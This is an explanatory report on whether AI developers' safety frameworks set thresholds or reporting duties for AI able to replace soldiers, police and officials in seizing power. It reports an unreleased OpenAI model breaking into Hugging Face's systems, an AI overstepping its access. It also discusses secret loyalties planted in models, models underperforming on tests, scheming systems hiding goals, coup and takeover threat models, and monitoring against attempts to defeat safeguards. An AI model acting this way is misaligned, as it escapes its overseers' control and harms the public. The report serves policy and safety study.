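# Thresholds and reporting duties for AI that can replace soldiers, police and officials

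## What does it mean for AI to replace human enforcers, and what is a capability threshold?

Anyone who seizes or holds power illegitimately needs other people to carry out orders. Soldiers occupy the broadcaster, police make arrests, officials cancel opponents' permits, and technicians keep the telephone network running or switch it off. These people are *human enforcers*, and they can refuse an order, delay it or expose it. Since 2025, some researchers have argued that advanced AI could do much of their work, so a ruler who controlled it would no longer need their consent. If they are right, the ability to replace human enforcers is a dangerous one for an AI system to have. Developers already test their models for other dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They usually set a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability that calls for a stated response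 once a model reaches it.

### Why needing people limits power

Carrying out an unlawful order takes many people, and they can resist in different ways. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. An official seldom has to refuse outright, since she can ask for the instruction in writing, misplace a file or wait for a court to rule. Analysts and engineers can tell a journalist what they have seen. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that officials can resist because politicians cannot perfectly observe what civil servants want or do.

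The number of people involved matters too. Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon*, an opinion article, argues that a government can replace or pressure any single official, but will find it much harder to compromise many people in independent posts, each with their own professional ethics. Plotters also have to worry about what everyone else will do. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, says military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same.

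This check often fails. The same report puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at more than 200, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. The claim is therefore only that dependence on people makes seizing power harder and riskier.

Davidson and his colleagues argue that advanced AI would remove the limit. Their argument requires AI that can do the work of soldiers, civil servants and technical staff, and that has *singular loyalty*, meaning that it serves one person or small group above the law and all other interests. A ruler would not have to earn and keep the allegiance of such a workforce, as rulers must with human staff, and it would not leak information to reporters.

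Forethought does not expect this kind of loyalty by default, because there will probably be pressure to make AI systems follow the law and ethical norms as well as a leader's instructions, especially in government and the armed forces. But it says this pressure may fail for several reasons. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so there is a reasonable case for requiring military AI to obey him. Laws, instructions and ethical norms can conflict, and it is hard to specify in advance what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal. War or an emergency also leaves less time for scrutiny. In one of the report's scenarios, military officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without anyone deciding which takes priority.

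The report's forecast concerns AI systems that did not exist when it came out. They would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and public administration, and could control robots able to stand in for soldiers. The military scenarios depend heavily on those robots. A slower route, in which an elected leader dismantles the checks on his own office, is mostly desk work, so it presumably requires less capability. Governments also hold many legal powers that they do not fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit, for instance by making it affordable to pursue every minor offence by a political opponent.

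Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed to applications in July 2026, calls the loss of this check "coalition substitution and institutional capture". The coalition is the group of employees, soldiers, bureaucrats, judges and intelligence officers whose cooperation a would-be ruler has needed in the past. Once AI fills most of those posts, few people remain who could object. Longview lists singular loyalty separately, which is useful because an AI system with no special allegiance to anyone, which does whatever its authorised user asks, would already remove the clerk who might have said no. The remaining mechanism on Longview's list is *exclusive access*, where only one person or small group can use the most capable AI systems.

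These groups fear that the process will end in *extreme power concentration*, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over most other people, and nobody can contest or reverse it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, distinguishes two groups that leaders have needed. The first is the inner circle of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could depose the leader, as a company's board can remove its chief executive. The second is the wider population, which has kept a stake in government because the state needs its labour, military service and cooperation. Stead and Hobbs discuss the loss of both checks as part of entrenchment, the process by which power becomes permanent after someone has acquired it. Forethought similarly argues that, after a coup, strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler can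 discard even the allies who helped him take power.

### Watching subordinates and replacing them

*The AI Autocrat*, an essay by Gunitsky and Schneier in *Foreign Affairs* (2026), describes the same dependence from the ruler's side. Dictators need censors, police and intelligence analysts but cannot trust them, and the most capable subordinates are the most dangerous. Rulers have therefore tended to appoint loyal but mediocre subordinates, and have governed badly as a result. According to Gunitsky and Schneier, a ruler can use AI to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them.

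AI surveillance is further along. Gunitsky cites Zero Trust, a Chinese system that cross-checked more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it covered, which suggests that officials can sometimes resist surveillance as they resist other orders. Nagawa is less reassured, arguing that AI tools can now merge records once held in separate systems, and that illiberal leaders can use these tools to find and punish disloyal officials at scale.

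Surveillance does not replace human enforcers, however. This is the central objection that Lian (2026) raises in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* to the more alarming accounts of AI and autocracy. Lian argues that "seeing is not enforcing" and that a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Better monitoring makes refusal riskier, but it does not supply anyone to do the work when people refuse anyway.

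A *cooperation-replacement capability* is the ability of an AI system to do work for which someone seizing or holding power has needed human enforcers. A synthetic news presenter that reads a script is a very small example. It cannot protest as Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, did in March 2022, when she ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, said that some of her network's presenters did not exist, and she counted it as an advantage that the police could not search their homes.

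Governments have announced much larger replacements. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace about half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are ambitions, and most of the jobs concerned don't involve coercion. Armed forces are more guarded in public. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, an essay in War on the Rocks, counts the articles in the Chinese military's official newspaper asserting that a human commander keeps final authority over AI-enabled operations. There were 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, Xi Jinping removed most of the senior officers he had appointed to the commission that runs the armed forces. The essay interprets the purges and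 the turn to AI as signs of the same distrust, though the newspaper still maintains that AI cannot take a commander's place.

The main difficulty Gunitsky and Schneier see in the autocrat's plan is that engineers and data scientists have to build, maintain and retrain the AI systems, and the ruler cannot judge whether they are doing it honestly. An engineer could adjust which threats a surveillance system flags, or delay its alerts by a few hours while a rival marches on the capital. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and also deposed them. Russia's response when IT specialists began to leave the country in 2022 suggests that regimes take this dependence seriously. The government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages. Gunitsky adds that most autocracies will have to rent their AI from abroad,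 so foreign companies and the governments that regulate them will hold the power to refuse. In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the end of the month.

The strength of this objection depends partly on whether AI will also learn to do the engineers' jobs. Gunitsky thinks it will not in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent researcher who told him the opposite. Forethought expects AI to automate AI development and warns that this could leave only a few senior leaders with access to the strongest systems.

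The *remaining headcount* is the number of people whose cooperation an operation still needs once AI does the rest. If Gunitsky is right that some engineers will always remain, this number would be small but never zero. A ruler can watch, pay and flatter fifty engineers far more easily than fifty thousand policemen. The engineers' leverage also wouldn't necessarily help the public. Rome's Praetorian Guard had leverage over emperors, and once used it to auction the empire to the highest bidder. Gunitsky's objection shows that a ruler who automates his state takes on a new risk, but it is a much weaker reason for citizens to think that somebody will refuse orders on their behalf.

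### How a safety framework works

A *safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do if a model reaches a stated level of capability. The following example, about biological weapons, is simplified and does not reproduce any one company's text.

The developer first names the risk and describes how the harm would happen. For example, a person with some scientific training but no expertise in weapons might get guidance from a model that otherwise only a specialist could give. The developer then sets a threshold. "The model can answer questions about viruses" would be useless, because any model that can explain a biology textbook meets it. A better threshold would be that the model gives such a person substantial help towards making a weapon, beyond what they could get from books and a search engine.

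The next step is testing, but nobody can ethically run the real experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can ask the model questions that working virologists find hard, or have it find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. They can also give one group of novices access to the model and another group only the internet, set both the same harmless but related task, and measure the difference, which researchers call "uplift". Each substitute leaves some doubt about the real danger, so careful developers test at intervals and leave a margin below the threshold. The margin also allows for improvements in the model between tests and for abilities that testers may not draw out.

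Finally, the framework states what the developer will do if the model reaches the level. The developer might add filters that block dangerous biological requests, tighten security to prevent theft of the model, restrict who may use it, or delay release until those protections exist. The response can also include a *reporting duty*, a legal or voluntary obligation to tell a named body about a test result, a risk assessment, a deployment or an incident. The developer decides all this before it has a finished model and a commercial reason to release it.

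### What a model can do, what it is willing to do, and where it is deployed

*Capability* is what a model can do when a competent user makes a serious attempt and no safeguards interfere. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be highly capable in biology. To measure capability, testers need a version of the model without its usual refusals. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies have access to such "helpful-only" models, which have few guardrails. For human enforcers, testers need to measure whether AI can do the whole job. A political police officer has to read intercepted messages, decide whom they incriminate, draft the warrant and make the arrest. If AI can do everything except the last step, the ruler still needs people to make arrests.

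*Willingness* here means how a model responds to a request it is able to fulfil, and implies nothing about feelings or motives. Developers shape it through training, often towards a written description of how the model should behave. In the biological case, refusal protects the public from the user, but in the case of enforcers it would have to take the place of a soldier's or an official's conscience. A ruler who appoints a colonel cannot get the colonel's skill without also getting the colonel's judgement about which orders are lawful. With AI, developers can adjust skill and judgement separately, and a head of state who commissions the system may have a say in how they do it.

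Human operators are currently responsible for the legality of what military AI does, and according to Forethought, its designers build it only to follow instructions. Without those operators, the system itself would have to refuse some orders, and it is far from settled how that should work. Longview Philanthropy asks what a model should do with an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down later. Tests of what a model is willing to do can also mislead. A developer might have given the model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves properly during testing and serves its hidden principal afterwards. Someone could also instruct the same model to underperform in capability tests.

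*Deployment* is where people put a model to work, with what access and under whose control. A capable and perfectly obedient model on a company's servers begins to replace police only when a ministry connects it to police records and lets it issue instructions. Partial deployment can be enough for a coup, for the same reason that a few battalions have been. Forethought describes one important exception to the rule that deployment in the state must come first. A company or a group of officials with exclusive access to very advanced AI could use it to design and manufacture weapons in secret, even if no army or ministry had adopted the technology.

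A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense in early 2026 mixed questions about what AI can do with questions about how it should be used. According to Talking Points Memo, the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic would not permit fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which is a claim about capability. He argued that mass surveillance would endanger democratic values, an objection that would apply however well Claude performed. The restrictions were conditions the company set for its customer, and a model's training need not match them. President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase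 it out. His order concerned only deployment, so a test of Claude's abilities would have given the same result before and after it. To learn of such changes, a regulator would need a *use trigger*, a fact about how AI is bought or deployed that calls for a report or an approval.

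## Who has asked for such thresholds, and what exactly do they ask for?

A few research groups, a philanthropic funder and the head of one AI company have come closest to asking for a threshold on replacing human enforcers. Most of them want developers to disclose what their models can do, or want limits on what governments may do with AI. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has asked for tests of whether a model could help with a coup, but left their design to later research.

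### What Forethought wants developers to disclose

Forethought asks developers to tell others when a model has powerful capabilities in AI research, military research, cyber operations, strategy or persuasion. This would apply even to models used only internally. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, developers had no duty to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. Forethought considers these models especially important because someone could use a model that does AI research to plant secret loyalties in later models.

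All five fields can help someone seize power. Military research produces weapons, and hacking could give a plotter control of the army's existing weapons. Strategy and persuasion help a leader win elections or convince opponents that resistance is hopeless, while AI research improves the other four. But a developer could report on all five without saying whether its model can run a tax office, process arrest warrants or command robots on a street.

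This gap is strange, because replacing people is central to Forethought's argument. The disclosure list omits public administration and robot soldiers, though both are part of Forethought's forecast. The report instead treats replacing staff with loyal AI systems as a risk factor, and does not ask developers to test separately whether a model could do this.

It does ask for a second kind of disclosure that would cover some of the gap, in which developers say who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power, particularly in the armed forces. If a ministry began replacing its inspectors with AI, this disclosure could reveal it, provided the developer knew what its customer was doing. But the warning would come late, because the inspectors would already be leaving.

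Forethought also wants each developer to assess the risk of an AI-enabled coup and publish the assessment, with sensitive passages removed. It doesn't specify a method, a schedule or a level of risk that would be too high. Even so, human enforcers fit more naturally in such an assessment than in a list of skills, because anyone who thinks through a coup has to ask whose help the plotters would still need. Because a company's own executives are among the possible plotters, Forethought wants independent auditors to have enough access to check the information and the redactions, and it wants legal protection for whistleblowers in case the audits fail. It would send the results to several bodies inside and outside government.

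In its report, Forethought says the safeguards it proposes should be in place when AI systems first become able to "meaningfully assist with coups". This reads like the beginning of a capability threshold, but Forethought doesn't explain how testers can tell that a model has reached this point, as a safety framework would. It judged that the AI of early 2025 was too limited to help much, but warned that the relevant capabilities could arrive quickly.

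Forethought describes only tests of safeguards. Independent groups would run a model through a wide range of scenarios to see whether it ever agreed to help with a coup. A separate team would try to obtain a version of the model without guardrails, or to insert a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. These tests are useful, but they measure the model's willingness to help with a coup and how secure it is, not whether it could do the work of an interior ministry. A model that refused in these tests might also stop refusing if the developer retrained it for a government customer.

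### Red lines for sales to governments

Forethought would also write protections into the contracts under which governments buy AI. The terms would restrict what officials could do with the systems and require the company to take precautions against coups. One suggested rule is that government AI should not serve partisan interests. Another is that no single person should be able to control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would have to pass through several officials or be approved by several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them. This would restore some of the human involvement that automation had removed, but Forethought does not say how many people would be enough.

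It argues that contract terms are hard to remove because a government cannot change them alone. This is true of the contract itself, but a government can stop buying from a supplier, as the Trump administration did in 2026 when Anthropic would not lift its restrictions. Such terms are therefore much stronger if every capable supplier insists on them.

In its 2026 call for proposals, Longview Philanthropy offered to fund work on the details of "red-lines" for what AI systems companies provide to governments, under what conditions, and "according to what publicly visible triggers". It expected typical grants of between $100,000 and $2 million a year across twelve areas, one of which was company policy. The call sets no red line itself and leaves open whether companies should adopt such lines voluntarily or regulators should impose them.

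The requirement that triggers be publicly visible is demanding. Outsiders see the result of a developer's internal test only if the developer publishes it, whereas a change in the law is normally public. Suppose a company announces that it will stop supplying AI to any police force whose government abolishes the rule that a human officer must sign each arrest order. Journalists could check whether the rule still existed and ask whether the company was still selling, which would make it awkward for the company to claim that nothing had changed.

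Longview thinks governments and companies will probably keep important developments secret, and a public trigger would miss those. An intelligence agency, for example, can automate its analysts' work under a classified contract without any visible change in the law. In other areas of its call, Longview partly addresses this by offering money to people who would monitor pressure on AI companies and track how governments use AI in critical functions. It also invites work on having chat logs and the records of AI agents treated as official documents that agencies must keep. Investigators could then reconstruct what an automated office had done, but only afterwards and only if someone still had the power to demand the files.

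### Choosing what to measure

Stead and Hobbs give a three-part definition of extreme power concentration, which offers some help to anyone deciding what a red line should observe. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power. That actor or group then uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people. Finally, the arrangement becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs wrote the definition to clarify the risk and give no metric or test.

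Each part calls for different evidence. Acquiring power depends on having something that rivals lack, such as a better model or far more computing hardware, so the useful measure is the gap between the leader and everyone else. A high score on a test means less if all the competitors have similar models. For computing hardware, Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

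Disempowerment is visible mainly in how institutions behave, for example when a government uses AI for mass surveillance or targets its political opponents. Observers would have to watch institutions, since the same model could be helping both a hospital and a secret police force.

Stead and Hobbs classify the replacement of people under entrenchment. They use the term "unitary leadership" for a leader who no longer needs his inner circle, and "human redundancy" for a state and an economy that no longer need the wider population. The natural measure for both is how many people a leader still depends on, and for how much. They cite no figures for this comparable to those for chips.

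Placing replacement in the final part could mislead someone who wants early warning. In Forethought's military scenarios, robots replace soldiers before the coup, which makes the coup possible. If testers waited until someone had acquired power, their findings might reach people who could no longer act on them. Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that their categories may overlap, and their account of political disempowerment includes an actor who uses AI embedded in government administration and law enforcement to overwhelm checks and balances. Replacement is therefore worth measuring at every stage. But the complete definition would make a poor threshold, because a developer who adopted it would have nothing to report until the damage was permanent.

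### Amodei's "fingers on the button"

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei, the head of a leading AI developer, argues that the need for human enforcers limits how repressive autocracies can be. His main fear about autonomous weapons and AI strategists is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He applies this to democracies too. They have safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on their own citizens, but a government might get around them with tools that need so few operators.

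*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei's remedies for this danger are fairly loose. He would forbid democratic governments to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda, and he would support new legislation or even a constitutional amendment to strengthen civil liberties. Autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice also have legitimate uses in defence, so for these he asks for caution and closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He doesn't say how many people must remain involved, or how anyone should test whether a system has reduced that number.

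He also suggests that AI companies publicly rule out actions such as privately stockpiling military hardware or letting one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. The second promise would be relevant to an executive who used AI systems as a private workforce to avoid asking employees for help. Someone would still have to define "large" and decide who inside the company would watch for such use.

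In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Developers would also have to promptly report safety incidents in the same areas.

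This list omits help with seizing power, which Amodei discusses in a separate part of the essay. Most of his proposals there are rules for the state. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, and a court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch". He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. He would also give anyone facing regulatory or legal action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in their case.

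These rules have an advantage over a capability test because they would limit an automated army whatever its score. But an off switch only partly replaces a soldier who can refuse. The soldier is already there when an unlawful order arrives, whereas the judges have to learn of the order in time and the switch has to work when they use it.

Amodei's company has also had a commercial interest in this market. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, an article about the January essay, describes the company's contract with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million. The Decoder argues that Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy at home, even though the contract does not fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines. The contract is a reason for someone other than the sellers to help set the conditions of sale, though it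 doesn't show that his proposals are wrong.

### Tests and reports for models inside companies

Apollo Research made the only direct request for a test, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The report concerns internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to work first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. One of the two dangers they examine is that a company could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

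Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies and third parties develop "coup evaluations", which would assess both a system's capability and its propensity to aid in a coup. Propensity here is close to willingness, as explained above. The proposal is one sentence long, and a footnote leaves the details to further research. The evaluation's designers would have to decide whether "aid in a coup" covers only planning, hacking and weapons, or also the ordinary work of soldiers and officials.

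The procedure around the missing test is much more developed. A company would extend its safety framework to internal use and state in advance how it would respond to different test results. It would test each highly advanced system before employees could use it. Depending on the results, it might restrict access, monitor use more closely, share more information with the government or, in the most extreme case, not use the system at all. A dedicated board would make the final decision. Stix and colleagues put tests for scheming first. These check whether a system pursues goals of its own and hides them from its developers. A scheming system could deliberately do badly on every other test, including one about coups.

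Stix and colleagues also describe a threshold based on replacing a particular kind of worker. They say companies may need very strong protection for their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, by the time an internal system can replace a top AI researcher. This is mainly to prevent theft and other unauthorised use. But Gunitsky expects a ruler to go on needing the engineers who run an automated state, so a developer that tested for this threshold would already have a partial measure of how many people the ruler still needs. The same approach could presumably work for an intelligence analyst or a permit officer, whose tasks may be easier to describe.

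The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has concentrated on reporting. Acharya and Delaney warned in an earlier paper, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them attractive targets for theft, misuse and sabotage. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give the recent example of Anthropic, which had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

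IAPS proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model, and argue in the report that the model is safe to use. It intends this as a single reporting standard for the relevant rules in California, New York and the European Union. Developers would share information about insider threats mainly with regulators, in confidence. An executive who used an unreleased model to gain power would be an insider threat in the ordinary sense of the term, so these reports could be relevant to exclusive access.

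These reports would be less useful for detecting the replacement of officials. IAPS suggests that developers can generally report only on their most capable or highest-risk internal model, but a ministry might be able to automate its permit office with a model that has been on sale for a year.

### Four kinds of proposal

None of these proposals gives a number or describes a test for the ability to replace human enforcers. They fall into four kinds, which differ in who would have to act and when. Amodei's rules for autonomous weapons fit these kinds least well. They are closest to a condition on sale, but they would bind a government by law no matter who supplied the weapons, even if the supplier was a state laboratory that never signed a contract.

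| Kind of proposal | What it would require | Closest example | What its proposers leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in a safety framework | The developer tests a model before internal use and responds as it promised in advance | Coup evaluations, from Stix and colleagues | The test itself, and the result that would call for a response |
| Disclosure duty | The developer tells others what its models can do and how customers use them | The five fields and the information on use, from Forethought | Whether a model can do the work of soldiers, police and officials |
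| Risk assessment | The developer estimates a danger, or argues that a model is safe to use | The coup-risk assessment from Forethought; the internal-use reports from IAPS | For coup risk, the method and the acceptable level |
| Condition on sale to governments | The supplier refuses or restricts a sale, or the buyer accepts limits on use | The red lines that Longview offered to fund; the contract terms from Forethought | The trigger, and the number of people who must approve an order |

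## Which capabilities do developers' safety frameworks list today?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety framework has a threshold for AI that can replace human enforcers, or for coups, concentration of power, surveillance or autonomous weapons. Between them, the two frameworks cover AI that could help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking or manipulation, automate AI research, or act against the people who run it. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon probably have the same gap, though the evidence is less direct. Some entries in the existing frameworks do measure whether AI can take over a particular kind of job. Anthropic discusses human enforcers in a separate document that sets rules for how its models should behave.

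### The risks on the lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, has four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers help for people with basic technical training, and the other covers help for expert teams seeking weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. The third covers AI systems trusted with enough access to commit catastrophic sabotage. The fourth covers the automation of research in fields such as robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic (2026) has since issued three updates, the latest in May. Its summary of them lists new wording for two thresholds and stronger outside review, but no new risk.

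OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law. The new framework covers cyberattacks, a wider group of weapons that includes nuclear and radiological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. Manipulation is related to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from the older framework a year earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the older one remained the foundation of its approach.

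The most detailed comparison of other developers is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. It assessed twelve companies and found that nine monitor two to four kinds of risk. These are usually drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which for some companies includes automated AI research.

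| Developer | Version | Risks on the list | Entry nearest to replacing human enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.0, February 2026; updated to 3.3 in May 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Automated research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | AI self-improvement |
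| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Loss of control, because its upper tiers describe a model that works as well as human experts |
| Google DeepMind | Edition current in 2025 | Cyberattacks; weapons of mass destruction; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control | Automated AI research |
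| Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon | Editions current in 2025 | For most companies in the SaferAI study, two to four of the risks named above | Automated AI research, where a company lists it |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek (China) | No framework at the time of the SaferAI study | None | None |

The first three Chinese companies promised frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not published them when Stelling and colleagues wrote. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise.

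Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks therefore leave out cooperation replacement. The other companies' frameworks probably do too, but a comparison by broad type of risk could miss a single scenario in one of them, and some of these companies may have revised their frameworks since the comparison.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would change its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI had found that another upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite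 as already under way.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for its existing framework yet. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical under that framework and linked to the April 2025 update. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was working on a framework for its new practices. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release.

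The new practices mostly concern models that misbehave. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has other AI systems monitor them for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that followed instructions to help an executive or a minister do without staff might do none of these things. The rewrite could still list new risks, but the incidents that prompted it give OpenAI little reason to look for this kind of use.

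A later proposal has the same limitation. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first threshold would prioritize monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring general ability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

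They argue that competition between AI companies helps to prevent concentration of power, and they want humanity to keep control of its future. But humanity could keep control of AI while a few people used it to control everyone else. A measure of general ability would probably rise as models became better at officials' work, but it wouldn't show which officials a government could do without.

### Automated research

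Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the entry that comes closest to the replacement of human enforcers. It covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, excellent research teams. Anthropic limits it to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. The company is therefore already considering power, though apparently more between countries than between a ruler and his own people.

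For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research. It considers this easier to assess than research in other fields and expects current systems to be relatively good at it. It also warns that faster AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner. This entry would cover the work of some of the engineers whom Gunitsky and Schneier call digital praetorians, but not the work of police officers or tax inspectors.

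Anthropic's threshold is based on the speed of AI progress. A model reaches it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. For someone planning to seize power, the number of people involved matters more than speed. If a company kept its usual pace but cut its research staff from a thousand to twenty, the speed measure would not reflect the cut, even though almost everyone who might have noticed a secret loyalty in the next model would be gone. A model that could replace 980 researchers would probably speed up research too, so the two measures should often rise together, but a company that wanted to know how many researchers remained would have to count them separately.

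An earlier version of the policy came closer to counting jobs. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced a separate threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 it decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0, released two weeks later, has no separate entry for this job, although the company says it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

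This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to write a similar threshold for officials. Anthropic employs AI researchers, knows what their work involves and can ask them whether a model could do their jobs. It would know much less about the work of a police analyst in another country, even if that work is easier to describe.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement also refers to a job. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, quotes the starting level as roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. In this comparison, the researchers keep their jobs and get more done, and the threshold doesn't require OpenAI to consider whether it could then manage without some of them.

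Anthropic's framework also addresses the danger that a company's leaders might misuse its models. Once AI can automate research on this scale, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even insiders with the greatest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This directly addresses exclusive access, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations alone. Its own plan is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems, though someone would still have to be willing and able to act if this search found such behaviour by the chief executive.

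### Hacking, sabotage and loss of control

Hacking thresholds already measure one small case of cooperation replacement. Intelligence agencies employ people to break into computer systems. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, all "without a person guiding each step". A ruler with such a model would need fewer hackers. OpenAI treats the ability as dangerous because of the attacks it makes possible, but its test also provides some evidence about whether intelligence agencies still need those employees.

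The description of Astra suggests that developers could write similar thresholds for other enforcers by naming a task and specifying how little human help the model needs. OpenAI says the risk tiers in its newer framework describe things a model might help someone do or do on its own. Processing arrest warrants would fit that format.

Anthropic's entry on sabotage covers a system only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it has some ability to pursue goals and conceal what it is doing. Anthropic expects the entry to apply first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. It includes sabotage that someone has deliberately directed, so it could cover certain secret loyalties. A ministry that used Claude for most of its work might eventually come within the entry. But Anthropic would then be assessing whether Claude could sabotage the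 ministry, which would not address the danger of a minister misusing a system that faithfully carried out his orders.

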